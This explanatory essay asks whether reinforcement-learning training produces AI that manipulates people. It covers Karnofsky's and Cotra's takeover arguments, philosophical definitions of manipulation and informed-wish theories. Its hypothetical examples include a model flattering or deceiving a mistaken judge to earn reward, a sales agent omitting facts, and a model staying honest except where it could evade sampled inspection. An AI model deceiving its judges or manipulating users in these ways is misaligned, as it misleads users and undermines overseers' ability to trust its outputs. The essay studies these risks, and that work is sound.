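# Does trial-and-error training produce AI that manipulates people or AI that refrains from it?

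## The claim and the kind of training it concerns

In black-box trial-and-error training, developers let an artificial intelligence (AI) system attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The developers choose the tasks and the scores, but they do not write the procedure the finished system follows. The training is called "black-box" because they mostly cannot determine that procedure by inspecting the system afterwards. Most of the techniques come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with reward. AI companies use them to turn a network that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions.

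AI safety researchers disagree about how systems trained by trial and error will treat the people who use and judge them. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought it likely that almost any such training would by default teach a system, roughly, to "Manipulate humans as needed" in the service of some arbitrary goal or combination of goals. He did not expect the alternative, an AI that would "Refrain from manipulating humans" and "do what they'd want if they understood more about what's going on".

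Manipulating someone means, roughly, influencing them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. A manipulating system is one that manipulates people whenever this serves its aim. A refraining system does not manipulate people and acts on their informed wishes, meaning what they would want if they understood more of what is going on. A system might fit neither description. It might never manipulate anyone and still work towards something its users would reject if they understood it, or it might flatter its judges out of habit, with no further goal. So evidence that a system is not a manipulating one is not yet evidence that it is a refraining one.

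### How the training works

In Karnofsky's simplified account, the system receives a task and makes an attempt, which is fairly random at first. It then gets information about how well the attempt went and adjusts to do more of what works. People may judge the attempts, especially when the goal is fuzzy, such as "produce helpful scientific insights". After enough rounds, the system is good at the task, but nobody knows much about how or why.

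The adjustment has a precise form. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of learning rules that he named REINFORCE, and the methods that developers use on language models descend from it. In modern notation the basic update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy π is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in situation s. For a language model, s is the prompt and a is the response. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The reward is r, the baseline b is usually an estimate of the reward to expect in that situation, and α is a small positive number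 that sets the size of the step. Each step makes an action more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Williams proved that, on average, these steps move the parameters in a direction that increases expected reward. The baseline makes individual steps less noisy without changing their average direction, which is why recent work on language models, such as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), still uses one.

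Suppose a policy can respond to a weak essay with either flattery, which it chooses with probability p, or frank criticism. With a convenient choice of step size, Williams's rule becomes Δp = ρ(r − b)(y − p), where ρ is the learning rate and y is 1 for flattery and 0 for criticism. If p = 0.2, ρ = 0.1 and b = 0.5, a flattering answer that earns a reward of 1 raises p to 0.24, and one that earns nothing lowers it to 0.16. The average change in p is ρp(1 − p) times flattery's average reward minus criticism's average reward, with the subtraction done first.

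Nothing in that expression depends on why an answer earned its score. If the judge scores flattery highly, flattery increases at the same rate whether the judge was right or mistaken. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a behaviour that the policy almost never tries gains almost nothing, however well it would have scored. The system's behaviour before the rewards begin therefore has a large influence on which behaviours they can strengthen.

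The reward can come from a person, a game score, a software test or another model. People are slow and expensive judges, so developers commonly train a model to stand in for them. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The probability it assigns to a person preferring one response over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model then scores far more new responses than people could read, and training adjusts the policy to raise those scores, which are predictions of human approval.

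### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Many tasks take a long series of actions before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. Williams dealt with this by delivering one reward at the end of an episode and multiplying it into the update for every step. A reward of this kind, given for the end result whatever steps led to it, is called an outcome reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a high-reward attempt raises the probability of all the actions in it. If a sales agent closes a deal after forty messages, one of them misleading, the misleading message gains probability along with the thirty-nine honest ones. Over many deals, accidental gains average out, and the misleading message keeps its gain if and only if attempts that contain it do better than attempts that do not.

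Developers can also reward individual steps. Lambert describes process reward models, which score each step in a chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. An outcome reward model learns only from the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument counts as a success. A process reward model could mark down the misleading sales message even though the deal closed, but a dishonest step would still get full marks if the model failed to detect the dishonesty.

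Karnofsky's argument about aims mainly concerns training that rewards certain end results and leaves the system "a lot of freedom in how to get there". His colleague Ajeya Cotra described a more mixed arrangement in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Her evaluators inspect actions as well as results, and they may give a system that wins a game by cheating a much lower reward than one that loses honestly. Since Karnofsky names her essay as his most direct inspiration, the worry does not depend on developers ignoring the steps altogether.

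### What an aim is

Karnofsky uses "aim" to mean selecting choices and plans to reach a particular state, which doesn't require consciousness or feelings such as desire or malice. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which aims for checkmate in this sense. Deep Blue calculates what might follow from each available move, and the more likely a plan is to end in checkmate for its side, the more likely it is to choose the moves in that plan.

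Karnofsky then imagines an assistant with a web browser and limited access to a bank account, whose user asks for a great television at a great price. Its possible moves are far more varied than a chess program's. It can email sellers, make phone calls, or write and run code. Misleading a seller could help it get a low price, much as a sacrifice can help win a chess game. Karnofsky does not claim at this point that the assistant would do this, and he grants that a company would probably notice such emails and stop them. He also points out that the assistant may be aiming for a high satisfaction score from its user rather than a great television at a great price. These aims are nearly the same unless the user misjudges the television.

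The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker on one point. Programmers made checkmate the object of Deep Blue's search, but nobody writes an aim into a trained network. The update rule above has no term for an aim and only makes actions more or less probable. Karnofsky argues that developers will push systems towards doing whatever it takes to reach a result, and that systems which do this are "best modeled" as having aims. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a somewhat stricter definition, under which a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This definition concerns what happens inside the network, so observers could be wrong about whether a system meets it even when they can predict the system's behaviour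 quite well by treating it as having aims.

### What "by default" assumes

Karnofsky's claim is conditional. He assumes that developers build extremely capable systems with methods like those of 2022, in a world otherwise much like that of 2022. He also assumes that they keep trying to make systems more autonomous, creative and ambitious, that they succeed, and that they take no specific measures against the problems he describes. He chose this last assumption as a starting point, to see what would happen if nobody intervened, though he thought it uncomfortably possible that few people would.

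Karnofsky also assumes that a system will do whatever it takes to perform as well as possible in training, even if that requires human-like reasoning about how human psychology works and how to exploit it. A less capable system might instead learn a simpler rule that scores almost as well, which would weaken his argument.

In her essay, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex using reinforcement learning on many kinds of difficult work, with rewards based on human judgments and other measures of performance. She calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks" and argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold.

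- **Racing forward.** Companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could overpower humanity.
- **Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far.** Larger models and harder tasks are enough, without a new training strategy, to yield systems that advance science and technology on their own.
- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

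Cotra finds the assumption about scaling plausible. She says she adopts the other two for the sake of analysis, not because she believes them.

Cotra's assumptions overlap with Karnofsky's, but she has developers doing much more about safety. In her scenario, Magma's staff look for deceit, penalise what they find, change the training data and test again, until no test they can devise shows Alex misbehaving. A company that does ordinary safety training is therefore still within her scenario. It would fall outside if it gave feedback on a model's internal computation instead of its behaviour, or if its supervision were strong enough that a system in training could not reliably find ways to deceive its supervisors. Cotra writes in the *Appendices* to her essay that a takeover is not inevitable, but that if people avoid it, she expects it will be because they switched to some other strategy.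 These distinctions separate routine safety work from the "specific countermeasures" that she and Karnofsky both assume are absent.

Karnofsky's essay makes three claims that readers often treat as one. The first is that training rewards manipulation, because judges make mistakes and a system can benefit from them. The second is that training will produce aims nobody intended, because very many aims would lead to good behaviour in training. The third is that powerful systems with such aims would cause a catastrophe, leaving AI rather than humanity in control of the world.

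Whether training produces systems that manipulate people depends on Karnofsky's claims about reward and about aims, and someone can accept both while rejecting his case for catastrophe. A chatbot that learns to tell people what they want to hear has learned something manipulative, but it may have no aim beyond the next rating. A system might also have an unintended aim so modest that controlling the world would not help with it, such as Karnofsky's example of sitting in a chair for five minutes. The case for catastrophe needs additional premises, chiefly that trained systems will have ambitious aims and that power is useful for nearly all such aims. Karnofsky calls his arguments for these premises reasonably convincing, "but less so than the rest of the piece".

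### How training in 2026 compares

Developers' own documents describe a process that differs from Karnofsky's sketch at several points. The most basic difference is that a current model first learns to predict an enormous quantity of text, a stage known as pretraining, so its trial and error does not start from random attempts. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a text corpus of more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The corpus includes prose in many languages, software code, mathematics and machine-written text, along with the prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning.

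One commenter on *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, the copy of Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that reinforcement learning on top of a language model starts from something like the distribution of texts that people write. Karnofsky, the commenter said, had tacitly assumed that dangerous goal-directed behaviour is likely enough at the outset for training to settle on it. Another reader replied that not knowing the starting point is no reason to think it benign. The same issue of the starting point appears in the two-action example, in the factor p(1 − p). The objection applies less to Cotra's scenario, because Alex also begins with prediction, and then imitates people, before any reinforcement learning.

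Written rules of conduct are a larger change. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it gave Claude Opus 4.7 substantial training after pretraining, aiming to make it an effective assistant that behaves according to the values in "Claude's constitution", a document the company wrote. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the constitution includes hard constraints that the model must follow even where it judges them unethical. Such rules can cover how a system gets results as well as the results themselves. But a stated training goal is weak evidence of what the training achieved. Under Cotra's definitions, a company that rewards a model when the company's judges think it has followed a rulebook is still making a naive safety effort.

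The judges have also changed. Alongside human preferences, developers now use verifiable rewards, where an automatic check determines whether an answer is right. Such a check can't be flattered, but it covers only what people have written into it. Language models do some of the grading for work that no simple test can settle. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how language models read transcripts in the training of recent OpenAI models and produce scores that feed into the reward. Cotra had already allowed for rewards from other models, so this still fits her scenario, though "the judge" whose mistakes matter is often a machine.

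The assumption that developers would take no special precautions has held up least well. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a significant number of workloads involving its Astra models remained paused until they met stricter security standards. It also reported that it was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and that frontier reinforcement-learning runs were among its priorities. The pause concerned the models' ability to hack computers and did not change the reward. Monitoring is more directly relevant to manipulation because it may catch a system deceiving its judge, but what the system learns from being caught depends on what the developers then do to its training.

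## What counts as manipulating a person

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their definitions classify the behaviour of AI systems differently. The rough definition given earlier doesn't specify what bypassing someone's judgement involves, or whether a system without human intentions can do it. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same trained system manipulates anyone.

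Five cases bring out the differences:

- **Hard bargaining.** An assistant that is buying a television tells the seller, truthfully, that its user will go elsewhere unless the price comes down.
- **Selected facts.** A shopping assistant accurately describes a television's excellent picture and leaves out that many of these sets fail within a year.
- **A feed tuned for clicks.** A social media feed learns to show whichever posts get the most clicks.
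- **Requested praise.** A nervous user asks a chatbot to say something encouraging about a poem before a reading, and it does.
- **A biased judge.** A system in training gives an answer it has reason to think false, because its judge is known to believe it.

### The main philosophical accounts

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

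Subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, would clearly bypass reason, because it would change behaviour without any deliberation. But most of what people ordinarily call manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, leaves the person still deliberating, so a literal reading of "bypassing" excludes it.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a less demanding version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and few would notice that the wording had influenced them. Nagging is the usual counterexample, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence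 nor its purpose. Peer pressure is often just as open.

A broader definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes too much. A graphic warning about smoking may work by frightening people without telling them anything new, and dressing smartly for an interview gives the employer little evidence about the candidate, but neither seems manipulative.

Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception beyond beliefs. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something of little relevance to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways. But emotional blackmail is a problem for this account, because the victim may have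 no faulty belief or emotion.

Defenders of the trickery view also disagree about whose standard decides that a mental state is faulty. Some say the influencer must regard it as faulty, while others say it must actually be faulty. A language model that repeats a common misconception from its training text gives users a false belief, but by the influencer's own standard it tricks them only if it somehow represents the claim as false. Outsiders can check whether the claim is false much more easily than they can check what the model represents.

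On the pressure view, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug without being convinced it is the best course, because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say an incentive becomes coercive when it is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. Pure misdirection is an obvious counterexample to the pressure view because it puts no pressure on anyone, so most defenders claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

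Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it does not explain why people use one word for both. Noggle's later "Mistake Account" (2025) offers an explanation: trickery leads people into faulty mental states, while pressure leads them into akratic choices, or choices against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether manipulative pressure works that way. For example, a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have sensibly judged that the peace was worth the money.

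Michael Klenk (2022) focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. He argues that manipulators influence people by some method without caring whether it reveals reasons to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. On this view, a salesperson who will say anything to close a sale, true or false, manipulates customers even when the truth works best. The interview candidate is a difficulty for this account too. Candidates rarely ask themselves whether a good suit reveals a reason to hire them, so the account may count some ordinary self-presentation as manipulation.

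Some philosophers have given up looking for a single definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that none of the features usually listed is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and Shlomo Cohen (2025) holds that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the specific feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is a good way to read research on AI, because whether a model hid a relevant fact does not depend on which theory of manipulation a reader prefers.

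It also helps to define manipulation without assuming it is wrong. Most philosophers reject definitions that build in wrongness, and many think manipulation is sometimes justified, for example to get a captured terrorist to reveal where a bomb is. Cohen counts some harmless social tact as manipulation. If he is right, an AI that refrained from all manipulation would be rather tactless, and fewer people would want developers to build one.

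### Manipulation without a human intention

Many accounts require the manipulator to intend something, which seems to exclude software, but the requirement may be weak even for people. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means, and that manipulators need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The woman is trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend to.

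An algorithm might arrive at a manipulator's tactics without any thought. Suppose a platform's software tries out many notifications and layouts and keeps the ones that lead people to buy more. It may settle on a false countdown timer. A person who chose the timer to increase sales would be manipulating customers. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation needs no intention, while others call the timer only "manipulation-like". On Klenk's account it is manipulation, because the software's selection process doesn't depend on whether the timer gives anyone a reason to buy. One could also blame the designers for taking too little care over what their software might learn.

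Computer scientists have tried to replace intention with something they can define precisely. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a causal diagram, with arrows running from the system's decision through the things it affects to the quantity it maximises, called utility. They then ask whether the system could gain utility by controlling a particular variable, such as a user's opinion. If so, there is an instrumental control incentive on that variable. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*,

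$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

X is the variable in question, U is utility, and pa^D is what the system observes before it decides. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else followed from the decision the policy actually makes. The inequality holds when the system's influence on X, apart from its other effects, changes the utility it gets.

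In a made-up example, a feed's users click 30 times an hour, plus 5 times if the feed shows them an angry post and another 20 times if they are agitated. Angry posts agitate them and calm posts do not, so showing an angry post brings 55 clicks. If the feed showed the angry post but the users' mood stayed as a calm post would have left it, the feed would get 35. The two numbers differ, so the feed has an incentive to control its users' mood.

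Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers instead reward such a feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the original user, whose opinions the feed has not yet changed. In the example, the angry post would then earn 35 regardless of its effect on mood, so the feed would no longer have an incentive to control mood. But the calm post would earn only 30, so the feed would still show the angry post and users would still become agitated. Their agitation would now be a side effect, an influence that doesn't affect the reward.

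Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use control incentives to define intention. If a system has an incentive to control something and does influence it, they count the influence as intentional, however the system works inside. They apply this definition to "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, and which may include someone's political beliefs. Removing the incentive makes such things safe only if side effects are also unlikely to harm them, and Farquhar and colleagues call proving this an open challenge. The mood of the users in the example would fail that condition.

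The method is also limited because it requires knowing what causes what and cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. It describes optimal policies, but training may produce policies that are far from optimal. The most important limit here is that an incentive to control beliefs is not always an incentive to manipulate. A maths tutor whose pay depends on exam results has an incentive to change what pupils believe about algebra, and the best way to do that may be to explain algebra well.

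In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger found that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Their definition uses the first three. Roughly, a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies these terms to European law, says a system has intent if it can be understood as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition of intent separates systematic influence from accidents without requiring the system to reason as people do.

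The two definitions of intent can lead to different conclusions about the same behavior. The policy that learned to flatter weak essays because flattery scored well has an incentive to influence its judge and does so, which makes the influence intentional under Farquhar and colleagues' definition. Under the planning definition, the flattery may be a habit with no intent behind it, even if habit and intent are hard to tell apart from outside.

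Defining manipulation by covertness brings back the problem of nagging, so *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers a more recent definition that requires both covert steering and an objective the user cannot see. This definition suits a chatbot with a secret sponsor, but it is too narrow for a sales assistant that openly works for a shop. Users know that assistant's objective, so the definition would not count it as manipulative even if its choice of facts misled them.

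In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. He defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, regardless of the speaker's state of mind. An evaluator could apply this definition without knowing how the system works internally, but would need to know what people would choose under those conditions, which is also hard to determine.

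### How the accounts classify the five cases

The table applies five of these ideas to the cases. Some entries are debatable, because the philosophers did not write with these examples in mind.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Disregard for reasons | Incentive to control beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | No | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Selected facts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if sales bring reward |
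| Feed tuned for clicks | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes, if actual clicks bring reward |
| Requested praise | No | Only if it misleads the user | No | Arguably | Only if the user's reaction affects the reward |
| Biased judge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Honest persuasion gives people reasons they can assess for themselves. The assistant that bargains truthfully comes close to this, since the prospect of losing a sale is a real reason to lower the price. Inventing a rival offer would be lying. If the assistant had learned that the seller was desperate for cash that day and kept stalling to exploit this, there would be a stronger case for calling it manipulation, even if everything it said were true. Coercion would require something much worse, such as a threat to wreck the seller's business.

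*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* gives negotiating as an example of how an assistant might manipulate people, a broader use of the term than most of these accounts support. If ordinary bargaining counts, the claim that trained systems manipulate people is easy to establish and not especially alarming. The claim is harder to establish and more worrying if manipulation must involve hiding something or exploiting a weakness.

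The shopping assistant misleads the customer by leaving things out. It never lies in the usual sense of asserting something it believes to be false, so an honesty test that checks sentences one at a time is not enough. But every summary leaves something out, so an evaluator has to ask whether the omission would have mattered to the customer's decision and whether the assistant systematically makes such omissions when they increase sales.

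Whether a feed tuned for clicks manipulates people depends on the definition. The feed contains no false statements about itself, and some users may want exactly what it shows them. On Klenk's view, it is manipulative because it selects posts by their effect on clicking. On the incentive view, the answer depends on how its developers calculate the reward, which an observer could not learn from the posts.

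Flattery is praise meant to please rather than inform. People can flatter manipulatively, to get something or to cloud someone's judgement, but the user with the poem asked for encouragement and knows that the chatbot is supplying it. Cohen would still call some of this praise manipulation, because his broad usage includes non-rational influence that soothes people's insecurities. On the narrower accounts, the praise becomes manipulative if the user then asks whether the poem is ready to publish and the chatbot keeps the same tone to earn a good rating.

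Karnofsky uses himself as an example of a biased judge. He imagines that an article he wrote about relations between men and women before agriculture was wrong, and that he defensively gives an AI system a low mark for correctly saying so. The system then agrees with the article and gets a good mark. Although he already held the false belief that the second answer repeats, the answer leads him to think that it is good and that the system is reliable. If the system gives this answer because he will approve of it, it is exploiting a weakness in his judgement to get the mark, which clearly fits the working definition. However, a system that was simply mistaken about the history would give the same answer.

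### The developers' rules

AI companies have to turn these distinctions into instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats being non-manipulative as part of honesty. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The smoking warning would therefore be allowed if the danger were real. The shopping assistant would break the rules, because the document counts creating a false impression through selective framing as deception.

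Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage that gives a reason for the strictness, which is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as the systems become more capable and influential. Anthropic describes honesty as close to a hard constraint but does not make it one. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company reserves hard constraints for some especially high-stakes behaviours and otherwise relies mainly on the model's judgement. Claude therefore largely has to decide where the boundary between tact and flattery lies.

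The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering included psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. An agenda is close to what Karnofsky calls an aim, so the rule addressed his worry quite directly. A separate rule against sycophancy covered flattery and the habit of pleasing people without an agenda.

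Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and in September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could use the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in a way that would likely cause severe harm. A model that could talk voters or officials into almost anything might reach this threshold without ever having manipulated anyone, while a chatbot that flattered every user about their poetry would not come near it.

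### Manipulating people "as needed"

Karnofsky's phrase "Manipulate humans as needed" describes a disposition to manipulate people under certain conditions, not a capability or a frequent behaviour. He suggests that training might teach the rule "Deceive and manipulate Holden when this would work well". Otherwise, the system just does the task as well as it can.

A system that tells its judge the truth unless a falsehood will score better could behave impeccably for months. Suppose it answers 100 questions and the judge has a mistaken belief about two of them. The system gives false answers to those two, matching the judge's beliefs, and honest answers to the other 98. An inspector who picks 20 of the 100 answers at random has about a 64% chance of picking neither of the dishonest ones. If the inspector shares the judge's mistakes, even examining all 100 will not help, because the two false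 answers will look correct.

How often a system manipulates people depends partly on how often it has something to gain. The shopping assistant has no reason to hide anything about an excellent television. A fall in the rate of manipulation might therefore mean that the system has changed, that its judges have become harder to fool, or that fewer opportunities came up. A high rate, in turn, doesn't show that a system manipulates people as needed. On some accounts, a chatbot that flatters everyone manipulates people often, but it isn't doing so as needed, because it also flatters people whose opinion of it has no effect on anything.

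The best evidence of the disposition would come from changing only what the system stands to gain. An experimenter could ask a system the same historical question several times, each time describing a judge with different known opinions. If the answers followed the judge's opinions only when that judge's score counted, the system would be behaving as Karnofsky's rule predicts. If the answers stayed the same, that would be some evidence of honesty, but only for opportunities that the system was able to recognise and exploit.

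## What people would want if they understood more

A system can avoid manipulating anyone and still serve people badly. A travel assistant that books whatever its user asks for might book a flight to Birmingham, Alabama, even though the user's calendar shows a meeting in Birmingham, England. The non-manipulative system Karnofsky describes would do better, because it acts on people's informed wishes. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he says developers often hope a system will behave as a person would want "if the human understood all the considerations that you can see". The system might instead learn a simpler rule, which is to do whatever the person literally rewards.

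In Karnofsky's wording, the standard depends on what information the system can access. An assistant that can't access the calendar does nothing wrong by this standard when it books the flight to Alabama. Many philosophers have used a stricter standard, full information, which has its own difficulties.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early paper on what goal to give a very powerful AI system, describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition", and gives several reasons why handing him box A would not help. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen differently. He wanted box A only because he thought it held the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known. These reasons all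 apply in Fred's case, but some can hold without the others. If Fred never opened box A, he would never be disappointed, but he would still have asked for box B had he known.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how far a guess about someone's wishes goes beyond what they now think. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once somebody explained, medium if they would agree only after long education and argument, and long if they would now find the wish incomprehensible.

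### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers developed the idea of informed wishes mainly to explain what makes something good for a person. Loeb (1995) identifies two intuitions behind it. One is that a person's good must be connected to what could motivate that person. The other is that motives based on full information are better than those based on ignorance or mistakes. Theories that appeal to fully informed desires try to satisfy both.

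*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gave an influential version. It compares a person, A, with A+, who is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means and ends. Something is good for A if it satisfies what A+ would want A to want, supposing A+ were about to be in A's position. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without realising it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

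The question is what A+ would want for A, because what A+ wants for himself could be different. For instance, A+ has no use for more information, but A may badly need it. Michael Smith, who defended a similar account of reasons for action in the 1990s, illustrated the point with a squash player who has just lost humiliatingly and wants to hit his opponent. A perfectly calm version of the player would walk over and shake hands. But the real player might lash out if he got that close, so the calm version would advise him to leave the court.

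Smith and Railton disagreed about how similar people's informed desires would be. Smith thought that fully rational people would converge on what to want in a given situation. Railton expected interests to vary with people's constitutions and circumstances, and he accepted that some people might have interests in things others find repulsive. If Railton is right, a system that acted on a cruel person's informed wishes might do something terrible to someone else.

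Railton also held that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus merely responds to those facts. So a doctor can find out what Lonnie needs by testing for dehydration, without having to imagine an all-knowing Lonnie.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that the all-knowing adviser may be impossible. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to grow up Amish is having little idea of the alternatives, and an adviser who has lived them all can't recover that ignorance. Sobel also worried that the adviser might see an ordinary, ignorant life much as people see severe brain damage, and prefer death to returning to it.

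Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that someone who had absorbed all this information might have a different character and concerns, so it is unclear why that person's advice should have authority over the original. Carlsmith (2021) gives an extreme example of this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, and he can't tell whether his enlarged self has discovered something precious or become alien to him.

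Sobel's and Rosati's objections to complete information are strong, but they are much weaker against small corrections. Lonnie could learn that milk is bad for dehydration without becoming vastly more intelligent, and he would still be recognisably himself afterwards.

### Everyone's wishes together

Yudkowsky proposed applying the idea to humanity as a whole. A powerful AI system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. The system would then act where those wishes agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

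Each part of the definition changes the answer. "Knew more" covers Fred and the diamond. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers a case in which Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. In the extrapolation, people would mature together because people form their views by talking to others, and someone reasoning alone in a padded cell might reach strange conclusions.

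Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also distinguished two ways a person's extrapolated wishes might be unclear. "Spread" means several different outcomes are likely, and "muddle" means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.

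Yudkowsky proposed that the system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He had second thoughts before publishing, because requiring wide agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' original design.

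Yudkowsky intended the design only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish. The programmers would still have to choose an initial method of extrapolation, and he admitted that different reasonable methods might give different results.

### Three difficulties in finding out what someone would want

The order in which people learn things may affect what they end up wanting. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who reads it before spending a year nursing the sick might end up with different values from one who reads it afterwards, even if both had the same experiences. Each might then be glad to have learned things in the order they did. If so, there is no single answer to what a better-informed version of the altruist would want.

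Railton suggested a partial reply. People are often confident about how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would not want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can be made up of many small ones, so a series of such predictions might reveal what someone would want with full information. Railton admitted that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which is the point in dispute. He also observed that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires. But people with similar desires may also look for similar information, so the pattern doesn't show that information alone would make their desires more alike.

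Another reply is to accept that what a person would want if they understood more is partly indeterminate. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible better-informed selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, even if they disagreed about much else. Where these selves disagree, a system could leave the matter open. Yudkowsky's design, for example, would call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, when the extrapolation became too chaotic. These replies work better for identifying mistakes that almost any informed version of a person would want to avoid than for choosing what that person should live for.

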